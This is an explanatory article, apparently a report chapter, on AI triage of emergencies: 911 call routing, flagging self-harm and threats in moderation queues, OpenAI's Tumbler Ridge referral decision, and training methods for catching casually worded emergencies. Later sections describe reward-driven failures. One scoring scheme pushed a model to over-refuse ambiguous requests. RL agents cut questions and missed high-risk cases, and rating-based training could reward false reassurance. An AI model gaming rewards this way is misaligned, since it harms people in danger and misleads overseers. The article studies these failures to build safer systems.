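TechRadar's *AI is coming to 911 dispatch centers* reports that Aurelian designed its system, Ava, to transfer callers who choose the wrong line or start describing what sounds like a real emergency. Ava could fail to transfer a caller who says, "It's not urgent, but there's a bit of a gas smell in the stairwell." A fixed rule for gas would transfer the call however relaxed the caller sounded, if the software recognised the words.

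The San Diego Sheriff's Office also uses AI to route non-emergency calls, and Toronto's police use the same technology. Dispatchers in San Diego still answer all 911 calls. The sheriff's non-emergency line received nearly 400,000 calls in a year, according to Figueroa. If one in 1,000 were a real emergency and the assistant failed to recognise one in ten of those, it would miss about 40 emergencies a year. Government Technology reports that the system can move callers up the queue, so some may still reach help sooner than before.

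Other places have limited the kinds of calls that AI handles. In Virginia, Fairfax County (2025) tested a system only on calls that didn't need police, firefighters or an ambulance, so the test couldn't show how well it would recognise an emergency. New Orleans has gone further and uses AI on some 911 calls, mainly about car crashes, according to *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (2026). When many people call about the same crash, one caller may be reporting a different crash or an injury that nobody else has mentioned.

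## Self-harm and threats in moderation queues: whom to alert, and when

Most people whose words reach a moderation queue haven't asked for a response, unlike people who ring a police line, even the wrong one. They may be writing to friends, or to a chatbot in a conversation they assume nobody else can read. The moderator often doesn't know the writer's real name, where they live or whether they post the same thing every week.

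An unnecessary alert takes a few minutes of a triage nurse's time, but an unnecessary call to the police can bring officers to the door of someone who was quoting a song. That person loses privacy and probably some trust in the platform, and a visit from armed officers can be dangerous for anyone who is frightened or unwell. People who hear about it may stop writing honestly about how they feel, which leaves moderators with fewer real signals to find.

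Whom to alert depends on who is in danger. Someone who writes that they have found a home for their dog and feel peaceful may be at risk themselves, and a friend could help. If a warning to stay away from Friday's match is serious, the people at risk are strangers, and the writer's friends may not be able to protect them.

### Ordinary words from people in crisis

Early triage systems for distress served people who had gone looking for support. ReachOut, an Australian mental-health service for young people, runs a moderated online forum. In a 2016 research competition, teams built classifiers that labelled the forum's posts green, amber, red or crisis, according to how urgently a moderator needed to respond. A false alarm did little harm, because it usually led a moderator to read a post on a forum meant for support.

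Crisis Text Line, an American service that people contact by text message, reported that the name of a common painkiller predicted a texter's need for emergency services better than the word "suicide" did. This makes sense because so many people who contact a crisis line mention suicide that the word does little to distinguish those in immediate danger from the rest.

The finding is a good reason to look beyond alarming vocabulary, but the same words may not be predictive on other platforms. For example, someone who names a painkiller on a football page probably has a headache.

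### Tests on indirect wording

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, tested eight models on 1,308 posts that hint at suicidal thoughts without stating them. The researchers had a language model write the posts, giving it thought patterns that psychologists link to suicide risk, such as all-or-nothing thinking, and a setting, such as a factory closure. They also had direct references to death replaced with imagery such as staring at a blank screen. Two annotators read each post, and the researchers kept only those in which both saw suicidal thoughts.

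The tested models wrote replies instead of assigning labels, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply was suitable. A suitable reply had to encourage the message writer to seek professional or social support, without worsening their distress or offering only general reassurance. The share of suitable replies ranged from 35.8% for the larger Llama model to 85.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

A model could recognise suicidal thoughts and still write a poor reply, so the low scores don't necessarily show the failure of detection that Li and colleagues infer from them. They also ran the test with a hint that the writer had "existential concerns" and an instruction to respond carefully. Harmful replies became rarer for seven of the eight models, but the share of suitable replies fell for six. The hint should have helped more if detection were the only problem, although it never mentioned suicide.

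Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, did ask for a label. Their system works like this:

1. BERT, a small language model that they trained on Reddit posts, reads everything. If a post is short and BERT is confident, its answer stands. This settled about 68% of the Reddit test posts.
2. Long or doubtful posts go to a second stage, which has two versions. In one, a large language model answers under three different prompts and the answers go to a vote, with BERT breaking ties.
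3. In the other version, a language model fills in a short form about each post, covering suicidal intent, distress, a plan, metaphor and any hint of farewell. Simpler classifiers then combine the form with BERT's estimate.

The researchers tested the system on Reddit posts, where suicidal thoughts are mostly explicit, and on 1,605 of the model-written posts, where they are always implicit. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the reported scores.

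| System | Suicidal Reddit posts caught | Other Reddit posts wrongly flagged | Implicit posts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, balanced prompt | 84.8% | 14% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5, told to flag when in doubt | 99.98% | 82% | 99.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, balanced prompt | 90.5% | 6% | 94.0% |
| BERT alone | 96.7% | 2% | 88.5% |
| Two stages, with the form | 98.1% | 2% | 99.4% |
| Two stages, with three prompts | 98.7% | 4% | 99.9% |

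With the balanced prompt, GPT-5's detection rate was 33 percentage points lower on the implicit posts than on the Reddit ones. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, did slightly better on the implicit posts, so indirect wording doesn't lower every model's detection rate. The prompt also made a large difference. Telling GPT-5 to flag when in doubt nearly doubled its detection rate on implicit posts, but it then also flagged about four in five ordinary posts.

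The near-perfect scores in the last column are weak evidence. Every post in the implicit set counts as suicidal, so a program that flagged everything would score 100%. A better test would include posts that sound similar but aren't dangerous, such as posts grieving a parent, quoting gloomy lyrics or complaining that exams are killing the writer. GPT-5 may also have been right not to flag some of the posts, since no real person in danger wrote any of them.

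The Reddit labels have a related weakness. Posts from the SuicideWatch forum counted as suicidal, and posts from a general forum for teenagers counted as harmless. Some teenagers on the general forum were probably in danger too. The two forums also cover different subjects, which makes their posts easier to tell apart than posts in a mixed queue.

Even if the results held up in use, false alarms would be a problem. Suppose 100 of 100,000 posts come from people at risk of suicide. The two-stage system with the form would catch 98 of those posts and wrongly flag about 2,100 others. About 4.5% of its flags would be correct, roughly the same as setting A in the running example. That may be acceptable if a moderator reads each flagged post, but not if each flag sends the police.

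GPT-5 is the newest model in either test, so the scores don't show how often the strongest models of late 2026 miss indirect wording.

Asking the writer is also less reliable here than for a rash or a dizzy spell. Song and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which 78% of patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in their last conversations. A platform can still ask, but it shouldn't dismiss the original concern because the writer denies it.

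### The account OpenAI banned but didn't report

In the best-known recent case, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user in June 2025 for describing scenarios that involved gun violence. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities. According to Mother Jones (2026), company leaders decided the case didn't meet OpenAI's threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police.

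On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. Two weeks later O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that human reviewers had considered both a ban and a police referral, and had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Despite the ban, the attacker had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public.

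O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, after bringing in mental-health, behavioural and police experts several months earlier. The new criteria cover users who pose a risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. She said OpenAI would refer the banned account under these criteria if it discovered the account today.

In *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), OpenAI still promises to notify police of an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, but the evidence that can meet that standard has changed. The change matters for indirect wording because a reviewer who waits for a target, a weapon and a date will miss anyone who stays vague.

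A stated target can also be wrong. *B.C. officials "shocked" and "angry" after report details Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (Joveski, 2026) relays a later Mother Jones investigation, which found that the banned account had discussed a mass shooting at a shopping mall. A warning based on that discussion would have given police the wrong location, but they would still have known whom to visit.

Any platform that lowers its threshold could, with little effort, apply the new version to the past year's closed cases. If OpenAI loosened its criteria before the attack, as "several months" implies, applying them to recently banned accounts might have led it to report this one to the police in time. O'Leary doesn't mention any such review in the letter.

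People involved in the lawsuits disagree about who decided not to alert the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints that students, teachers and others filed in September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the police, but that the department responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that political or public-relations concerns played any part and said the investigators report to him. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

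British Columbia has since sued OpenAI in California for failing to notify the police, according to Rossland Telegraph's *Attorney General’s statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI* (2026). The province has also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026).

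### Should platforms tell the police more often?

One argument for a lower threshold is that the police may know things the platform can't see, such as earlier visits to the house, a weapons licence or a complaint from a neighbour. A message that looks like a 5% risk to a moderator may look like a 50% risk to the police. If the platform waits until its own evidence is convincing, the police may never see the message alongside what they already know.

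Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the case shows the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. A legal duty to report would reduce the company's discretion and remove any temptation to consider how a report would look in the news.

Civil-liberties objections concern the much larger number of people who would never hurt anyone. People ask chatbots about violence because they are writing a thriller, studying a war or trying to understand the news, and they say things in anger that they don't mean. A low threshold would send some of their private conversations to the police, and they might never learn why officers had come. OpenAI gave a version of this argument after the attack, when a spokesperson said the company wanted to avoid the unintended consequences of overly broad referrals (CGTN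 2026, relaying The Verge).

The errors would probably also affect some groups more than others. In Mozannar and Sontag's experiment with tweets, the model wrongly flagged African-American English more often than other English. That is unfair when it gets a tweet deleted, and much more serious when it sends police to someone's home.

Too many reports can also make the police slower to find the real threats. American platforms send very large numbers of tips about child sexual abuse to a national clearing house. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in 2024 that officers struggled to decide which tips to pursue first, partly because many lacked important details. Threat reports could cause the same problem. An officer needs the writer's exact words, anything that identifies them or their location, and a sentence on why the reviewer was worried. OpenAI's promise of direct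 contacts with Canadian police should help with urgent cases, but it won't make up for details missing from a report.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), or only about two a day from a service with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI gave no baseline, so we can't tell from this figure whether the new criteria have increased referrals. The figure also doesn't show how many referrals led police to a real danger. The company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

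Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store what their users post, to alert the authorities if they become aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The duty applies whether the crime has already happened, is under way or is likely to happen. The service must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the country concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. If it can't tell which country is concerned, it must inform the authorities where it is established or has its legal representative, or Europol, or both.

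Article 18 requires a report on suspicion, which is a lower bar than a credible and imminent risk, so the danger doesn't have to be imminent. A social network in Europe whose staff had debated calling the police over similar posts would have struggled to argue that nobody suspected anything. It's less clear how the article applies to private conversations with a chatbot, or whether an automated flag that no person has read makes a company "aware". Because Article 18 covers criminal offences, it generally doesn't require a report when someone may harm only themselves.

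### Matching the response to the risk

A platform has several options between doing nothing and calling the police. It can show the writer a helpline, have a trained person read the conversation, or contact someone the writer trusts. Each stronger step can prevent more harm but does more damage if the alarm is false. Elkan's rule for a single threshold extends to this situation. With p as the probability of real danger, moving from a milder response to a stronger one is worthwhile when:

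**p > extra cost / (extra cost + extra harm prevented)**

The stronger step imposes an extra burden if there is no danger and prevents extra harm if there is. The values below are invented, use the same unit, and concern someone who may harm themselves.

| Response | Cost if there is no danger | Harm prevented if there is | Use when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline | 0.1 | 50 | 0.2% |
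| Alert a trusted contact | 20 | 300 | 7% |
| Call the police | 200 | 500 | 47% |

The right threshold for calling the police depends on the alternatives and on how much harm a visit could prevent. If the writer has no trusted contact, the alternative is a helpline number, and the threshold falls from 47% to 31%. For a threat against a crowd, a visit might prevent ten times as much harm, while the milder steps would prevent no more than before. The threshold then falls to about 4%, and the platform should skip the trusted contact.

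At 4%, though, about 24 of every 25 visits at the threshold would be to people who posed no danger. Anyone who finds that intolerable can argue that 200 is far too low a figure for the harm of a false alarm, because it covers only the harm to the person visited and leaves out everyone who becomes afraid to write. Much of the disagreement about referral is about that figure. If a platform published its own estimate, critics could at least dispute a specific number.

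A person should review the case before either of the two stronger steps. In the example with 100,000 posts, the average flag had a 4.5% chance of being real, which justifies showing a helpline but not alerting anyone. A reviewer who reads the surrounding conversation can often revise that estimate well up or down. OpenAI describes a similar process, in which reviewers look at the context and at patterns over time, then dismiss the case, refer it for deeper investigation or ban the account.

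OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users expressed a risk of self-harm or suicide, according to *ChatGPT Adds ‘Trusted Contact’ Feature to Send Alerts When Conversations Get Dangerous*. That is 150,000 people a week for every 100 million users, and spending five minutes reviewing each case would take more than 300 full-time staff. Review also means that a stranger reads a private conversation. The platform therefore has to let software show helplines automatically and save reviewers for cases where someone might need to act.

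### Alerting someone the writer chose

*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a middle step that OpenAI began introducing in May. An adult user can name one other adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with the contact. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the case. If they agree it may be serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up in a concerning way and encouraging them to check in. The message includes no details or transcripts.

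Alerting a trusted contact avoids several of the problems with calling the police. The user agreed to the alert in advance, chose who would receive it, and learns of it before anyone else. A friend may also recognise that "feels peaceful now" is out of character, or know that the writer has been giving things away for weeks because they are emigrating. OpenAI aims to review these cases in under an hour, which is fast enough to help in many crises, but the contact still has to see the message.

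The alerts depend on users naming a contact while they are well enough to think of it. The most isolated users may have nobody to name, and anyone can remove their contact at any time. Some users who learn that an alert is possible may also stop talking or move to another app. OpenAI hasn't published results showing how often the alerts are right or whether they help. For teenagers with linked accounts, the company may notify parents of signs of acute distress, again without giving them access to the conversation. This covers teenagers who would never have named a contact, but a parent can be one of the causes of the distress.

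Under its published policy, OpenAI may refer risks to other people to the police, while it responds to risks to the user through helplines, parents or a trusted contact, with advice to seek emergency help in the most serious cases. This separation is sensible for most conversations. It works less well when someone says they have already taken an overdose and has no contact on file, because a helpline only helps if that person is able and willing to call.

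A social network could apply the same steps to the two invented posts. For the writer who gave away the dog and the records, it could show a helpline straight away and have a moderator read that person's posts from the last few weeks. If the posts mention a move abroad, the moderator can stop there. If they describe a bereavement and sleepless nights, the moderator should alert a trusted contact, or the emergency services if there is no contact and the danger looks immediate.

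The football post needs a faster decision because the match is on Friday. The moderator should check whether the writer is connected to the school and whether they have said anything similar before. If the post still looks like it could be serious, the moderator should save it and send it to the police with the account details and the time of the match before deleting it.

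## How far training and prompting can reduce the misses

Low thresholds, human screeners, follow-up questions and fixed rules make up for an agent that misreads some urgent messages. If better training or instructions could teach the agent to recognise danger in casual words, the choice between these safeguards would matter much less. The agent would escalate the water-tablet message because it recognised the breathlessness as serious, without needing a rule about diuretics or raising many false alarms.

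Prompting changes the instructions a model receives with each message, while training adjusts the model's internal settings until it makes fewer errors on labelled examples.

### Counting misses more heavily

A classifier learns by reducing its loss, a number that grows as its scores move away from the correct labels. The simplest way to discourage misses is to multiply the loss on every urgent example by a weight, w.

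Take a group of messages that all look the same to the model, of which a share p are urgent. If the model gives each of them the score q, its average loss under the usual logarithmic formula is:

−w × p × log(q) − (1 − p) × log(1 − q)

This is smallest when q = wp / (wp + 1 − p). That score is above 0.5 when wp is greater than 1 − p, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the weighted model escalates when:

**p > 1 / (1 + w)**

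A weight of 200 therefore has the same effect as leaving the loss unweighted and lowering the threshold to 1/201, the threshold Elkan's rule gives. A service that accidentally does both counts the harm of a miss twice. With a threshold of 1/201 on the weighted scores, it would escalate any message with more than about a 1 in 40,000 chance of being urgent.

Weighting raises every score but leaves the messages in the same order. An agent that put the water-tablet message at one in 10,000 would now put it at about 2%, still far below 50%. It would also give 2% to any harmless refill request it couldn't distinguish from that message. These results are exact only for a model flexible enough to fit every group of messages separately. A small model that can't will fit the urgent examples more closely, so weighting may improve its ranking a little.

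In *CRS-Triage*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off on real emergency department records by varying how much more heavily training penalised under-triage than over-triage. Their model predicted one of five urgency levels from vital signs, the chief complaint and a few other details.

| Penalty ratio | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 12.6% |
| 2 | 10.8% | 14.1% |
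| 3 | 9.6% | 15.1% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 18.5% |

The first step, doubling the penalty, avoided 2.2 cases of under-triage per 100 patients and added only 1.5 of over-triage. Raising it from 3 to 5 avoided 1.6 cases of under-triage per 100 but added 3.4 of over-triage. Results on a second set of records were similar.

Part of the model estimates how complete and reliable each patient's record is. When the researchers removed that part, under-triage rose by 1.5 points and the overall accuracy score fell. Better use of the evidence can therefore reduce misses in a way that a heavier penalty can't.

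### Teaching the difference between tone and danger

Alarmed wording and real danger often occur together, so a model can get many labels right from the wording alone. To learn to recognize the danger itself, it needs examples of casual messages about emergencies and alarmed messages about minor problems. Here is a small invented training set for a clinic. Black, sticky stools can mean bleeding in the gut, which is especially dangerous for someone taking warfarin, a blood thinner.

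| Message | Label | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| "PLEASE HELP!! My poo's been black and sticky since yesterday and I'm TERRIFIED. I also need more warfarin." | Urgent | Danger in alarmed words |
| "hiya, need more warfarin. poo's been black n sticky since yesterday, bit grim lol" | Urgent | The same facts in casual words |
| "hiya, need more warfarin. poo's been a bit hard since yesterday, bit grim lol" | Routine | The same tone without the danger |
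| "PLEASE HELP!! I need more warfarin, I've only got three weeks' worth left and I'm TERRIFIED of running out." | Routine | Alarm without danger |
| "need more warfarin. poo's gone black since i started iron tablets so its probably that" | Urgent | An ambiguous case, settled by a rule |

A model that escalated everything would get the two routine messages wrong. A model that relied on tone would miss the casual message about black stools and raise a false alarm about the three weeks' supply.

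The iron tablets need a labelling rule because iron really can turn stools black. The clinic might decide that black stools are urgent in anyone taking a blood thinner, whatever explanation the patient offers. Without a rule, one nurse would label the message urgent and another routine, and the model would learn to label such messages almost at random. The disagreements between Noora Health's clinicians suggest that this problem wouldn't be rare.

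A blanket policy for ambiguous cases can also cause errors. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a scoring scheme for models that decide whether to refuse a request. On ambiguous requests, refusing earned 2 points and answering earned 0.5, whatever the accompanying picture contained, which encouraged the model to refuse too often. A revised scheme changed the score for refusing these requests to −0.2. A triage agent that earned points for escalating every vague message would have a similar incentive to escalate too often.

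Training can also penalise a model for scoring two versions of the same message differently. If the model scored the alarmed message about black stools at 0.9 and the casual one at 0.2, the extra penalty might be the square of the gap, 0.49. Training would still need the ordinary labels, because a model that scored every message at zero would avoid this penalty entirely.

Five messages would mostly teach the model about black stools. The clinic would need similar sets for dozens of dangers, and should leave some dangers out of training to test whether the model catches those too. Someone also has to check the rewrites, because a language model that writes the casual version may drop the detail that made the message urgent, leaving it wrongly labeled "urgent".

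Researchers already use edited examples of this kind. *MamaReason* (2026) describes contrast sets, which test a model with small but meaningful changes to a case, and counterfactually augmented data, which uses coherent edits to expose a model's reliance on misleading patterns. Current models handle such changes poorly. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of 28 models on pairs of cases that differed by one controlled change in the patient's information. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 48.3% of the pairs.

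The models had particular trouble withdrawing a warning when the reason for it disappeared. Extra medical training improved overall scores but did not remove this imbalance. This is a good reason to include many examples like the one about hard stools, where changing a single fact makes the message routine.

*MediEval* (2025) proposes a training method that could help with confident misses, which a lower threshold often fails to catch. The model learns to prefer a statement that the patient's record supports over an altered, false one. Preferring the false statement brings an extra penalty that grows with the square of the preference, so training penalizes confident errors much more than slight ones. For the casual warfarin message, the two statements might be "possible bleeding in the gut" and "ordinary refill request".

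### Training on invented messages

Real messages that describe emergencies in casual words are rare and private, so researchers often have language models write the training examples. In August 2026, Apartsin and Aperstein described 13 projects that used invented clinical messages to train or test models.

For a portal agent, a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, generated 2,799 usable messages labelled green, yellow or red. A classifier trained on them scored 0.81 for urgency, where 1 is perfect. Qwen itself, prompted without examples, scored 0.295. This was a very weak baseline, since guessing among three equally common labels would score about 0.33. The result shows that a clinic can train a useful small classifier on its own computers, at least for messages like the generated ones, but not that training beats a good prompt for a strong model.

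In another project, prompting did just as well as training. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.98 when prompted to sort simulated messages from women recovering from a caesarean section into four levels of severity, while the best trained classifier scored 0.974. But GPT-4o-mini had also written the messages, so it may have scored well because they matched the way it describes severe cases.

The emergency task shows most clearly the risk of choosing a model by accuracy. GPT-4 wrote complaints in the words of patients arriving at an emergency department, and the models labelled each as urgent or not.

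| Model | Accuracy | Recall (sensitivity) |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, a small trained language model | 96.4% | 59.4% |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 81.0% | 87.3% |

DistilBERT, the more accurate model, missed about four in ten urgent complaints. If 70 of every 1,000 complaints were urgent, which roughly fits the reported scores, DistilBERT would miss 28 and raise 8 false alarms. Logistic regression would miss 9 and raise about 180 false alarms, so it would be the better choice if a miss is more than about nine times as bad as a false alarm. DistilBERT might do even better with a lower threshold for marking complaints as urgent, so logistic regression isn't necessarily better at identifying them.

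Training a model on rough wording seems to help it handle rough wording later. In a project on ambulance crews' reports, the researchers added versions with transcription errors and hurried phrasing to the training data. Leaving those versions out lowered the score by 6.6 points for choosing a care area and 10.6 for choosing a specialty. But garbled speech is a different problem from a patient who writes "I'm sure it's nothing".

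Nearly all the tests in these projects used invented messages, so a high score may only mean that the classifier has learned the generator's patterns. The main exception used 5,000 real questions about medicines from online forums, which reviewers labelled. Critical questions were rare in the training data, so GPT-4.1 wrote more of them. GPT-4.1 scored 0.85 on real questions with this method and 0.78 without it, while the best trained classifiers reached 0.90. These results are encouraging, but they cover only medicines and include no separate scores for casually worded questions.

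Requests for invented messages could also reintroduce the original problem, because a model asked for "an urgent message" will probably write an alarmed one. A service should specify the danger and the tone separately, and ask for equal numbers of all four combinations (dangerous or not, alarmed or casual). Another project, on distress in cancer patients' messages, took the useful precaution of keeping the name of each message's label out of its text.

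### What better instructions can do

Prompting is faster and cheaper than training, and it can make a large difference, as it did when Noora Health put its clinicians' full rules in the prompt. A service could also include the five warfarin messages as worked examples, although a prompt has room for examples of only a few dangers.

Instructions about the relative harm of errors work best on models that reason before answering. When Yamin and colleagues kept reasoning to a minimum, the GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek models they tested barely changed their thresholds in response to these instructions. In a wider set of 1,248 case variants, where borderline patients also counted as emergencies, telling GPT-5-mini to put safety first while letting it reason raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 30%. Unnecessary referrals rose only slightly.

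*Act or Escalate?* reports a similar pattern in other decisions, including loan approval and the moderation of Wikipedia comments. The researchers gave each model a hint about how reliable predictions were in that type of case. The model then had to act on its own prediction or pass the case to a person. The penalty for a wrong action was four times the penalty for passing the case on, so the model should have passed it on whenever the stated reliability was below 75%.

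| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly | GPT-5-mini chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The researchers then trained Qwen on worked calculations of the expected costs. It chose correctly almost every time, even on a type of decision left out of training. When they removed the hint about reliability, its accuracy fell to about 84%, because it made up a figure and calculated from that. The training had taught it to use a probability but not to estimate one, which it would need to do for a casually worded emergency that comes without such a hint.

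Step-by-step instructions may even direct the model's attention to the wrong place. In one prompt, Srirag and colleagues told the model to understand the presenting complaint first, then extract red flags and other facts, and finally choose the most urgent level that fits. Starting with the complaint is normal clinical practice, but they found that models fixate on it. A prompt that asks the model to list every symptom before identifying what the writer wants would be worth testing on portal messages.

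A separate extraction step does not reliably prevent misses either. In one test in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026), a language model extracted the main fields from each emergency record. MedGemma then rated the patient from those fields and under-triaged 42% of the records.

Instructions can also improve one behaviour while making another worse. The prompt in CARE-BENCH raised most models' overall scores but made premature advice more common. The prompt changes in SIM-UT helped the Kenyan agent keep its warnings, but that agent also needed repairs to the software around it.

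Software can now search for better prompts. In *Simplicity is Enough*, Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that examines the worst-scoring examples, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. It generally keeps the new version only if the score doesn't fall. Their test tasks included customer-support triage. They also warn that scores on small tests vary enough between runs to mislead people about which prompt is better. A test with only a handful of emergencies would be especially prone to this.

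An automatic search for prompts that maximize accuracy could settle on one that never escalates anything. *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (2026) describes a safer approach, in which the score gives extra weight to catching emergencies and, in one task, reduces the penalty for ratings that are one level too urgent.

### Rewards and penalties

Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts at a task and makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. It seems well suited to triage because the designer can penalise a miss more than a false alarm, whereas ordinary fine-tuning often treats the two alike. *When2Speak* (2026), a study of when a model should speak up in a group conversation, found that such fine-tuning made models too reluctant to interrupt.

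The rewards imply a threshold, whether or not the designer intended one. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) gives an example from computer security, where a model either closes an alert or sends it to an analyst.

| | Close the alert | Send for review |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 1 | 0 |
| Real attack | −1 | 0.5 |

If p is the probability of an attack, closing the alert earns 1 − 2p on average and sending it for review earns 0.5p, so closing is better whenever p is below 0.4. Under these rewards, a missed attack is only 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. To make it 200 times as bad, the designer would have to change the reward for closing a real attack from −1 to −199.5.

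Even that might not work with GRPO, a popular training method in which a model attempts the same case several times and learns from the attempts that beat the group's average. The standard version divides each attempt's difference from the average by the spread of scores within the group. If six of eight attempts escalate an urgent message and two file it as routine, this division makes the misses count just as much against the model with a penalty of 1 as with a penalty of 199.5. The size of the penalty still matters relative to other parts of the reward, such as points for good communication. A designer who wants misses to count for more could leave out the division or include more urgent cases.

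Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*. They trained Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on conversations with simulated psychiatric patients, some of whom withheld or downplayed facts, using a reward that heavily penalized safety failures. They then tested the model on 256 new simulated patients designed to make it fail.

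| Failure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 30.5% | 12.9% |
| Missed warning signs | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Unsafe treatment | 6.2% | 0.8% |

An agent that sent everyone to emergency care would also have a low under-triage rate, so that figure can't show how much of the gain came from better judgement. Other results suggest that some of it did. Psychiatrists played the patients in 60 pairs of conversations, and other psychiatrists preferred the trained model's transcript in 46 of them. But the trained model took a median of 60 turns, compared with 8 for the original. Much of its advantage may come from asking more questions, which wouldn't help an agent that has to sort a single message.

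The trained model still under-triaged 33 of the 256 patients, most notably those who hid a crisis behind ordinary physical complaints. Some mentioned access to a means of suicide in the middle of a routine medical story. Schmidgall and colleagues therefore require safeguards outside the model before such a system is used. Their model was small and a larger one might do better, but these misses are a strong reason to keep the other defences for now.

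Reinforcement learning can also make agents worse at handling rare emergencies. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a small version of MedGemma on simulated refill requests, first with worked examples and then through reinforcement learning. The agent could ask questions before deciding how to handle each request, but it lost 0.03 points per question.

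| | After worked examples | After practising for reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, all cases | 0.318 | 0.431 |
| Average score, high-risk cases | 0.195 | 0.032 |
| Questions per case | 2.8 | 1.3 |

The model raised its average score by asking fewer questions, which saved points on the many harmless requests but lost them on the few dangerous ones. Extra reward for informative questions barely helped in this task, though it did help in a diagnostic one. Only seven of the 60 test cases were high-risk, and the result comes from a single training run, so the exact figures could easily be off. The incentive is plausible, though, because a real service would also want its agent to ask fewer questions.

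A bigger penalty for unsafe actions isn't a complete solution. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) includes a proof that, as this penalty grows without limit, a model in a high-risk situation will almost always choose the safe action. But the proof assumes that the model can recognize high-risk situations, and an agent that reads the water-tablet message as an ordinary refill request has failed to recognize one.

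### When only flagged messages get corrected

Many services would like to keep training an agent on its own mistakes. Nurses review the messages the agent flags, and the service adds their corrections to the training data, but nobody reviews the messages it didn't flag.

Under setting B, 30 days would produce 1,350 confirmed emergencies, 5,970 corrected false alarms, and 150 missed emergencies. The records would list most of the missed emergencies as routine unless someone noticed the mistake. A model retrained on those records would learn to label similar messages as routine.

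The error can then grow. Suppose 1% of messages of one casually worded type are urgent, but the agent flags only half of the urgent ones. The records would then show only 0.5% of that type as urgent. If the threshold for flagging is 0.8%, the retrained agent could stop flagging the type completely, and the nurses would have no more chances to correct it.

Leaving unflagged messages out of the training data doesn't solve the problem. The model would then learn only from messages an earlier version had flagged, and 199 of every 244 corrections would train it to be less cautious. ByteDance's TickIt has the same limitation, since staff could rate only the tickets it had escalated.

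An experiment by Murphy and Saenz shows how hard such a gap is to repair. When they removed all the high-risk examples from one model's training data, the model never chose emergency treatment, so reinforcement learning had no correct attempts to build on. When they kept 30% of the high-risk examples, the model chose emergency treatment in 21% of its attempts, but reinforcement learning still didn't reliably fix its performance on high-risk cases.

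Nurses therefore need to label some of the messages that the agent did not flag. A random sample is the least biased, but at setting B, nurses who read 100 of these messages a day would find only one missed emergency about every 20 days. A clinic could find more by also checking messages that scored just below the threshold and messages from patients who went to an emergency department soon afterwards.

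### When users rate the replies

If the agent also writes to patients, the service may train it on patients' ratings of the conversation. Patients who hear that everything is probably fine will tend to give a good rating straight away, while those who spend the night in an emergency department and turn out to be well may give a bad rating. A patient whom the agent wrongly reassured may be too ill to change the rating later.

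Even honest ratings after the event would be too weak a signal. Suppose people who turn out to be well rate reassurance 4.6 out of 5 on average and advice to seek urgent care 3.5. If 2% of those reassured were in danger and later changed their rating to 1, the average for reassurance would still be 4.5. For it to fall to 3.5, each person in that 2% would have to give a rating of about −50.

These numbers are invented, and the argument is about incentives, not a measured effect on triage. Schmidgall and colleagues addressed a related risk in their reward design by giving about half of the clinical score to diagnosis and management, so that the model couldn't earn a high reward through warmth alone.

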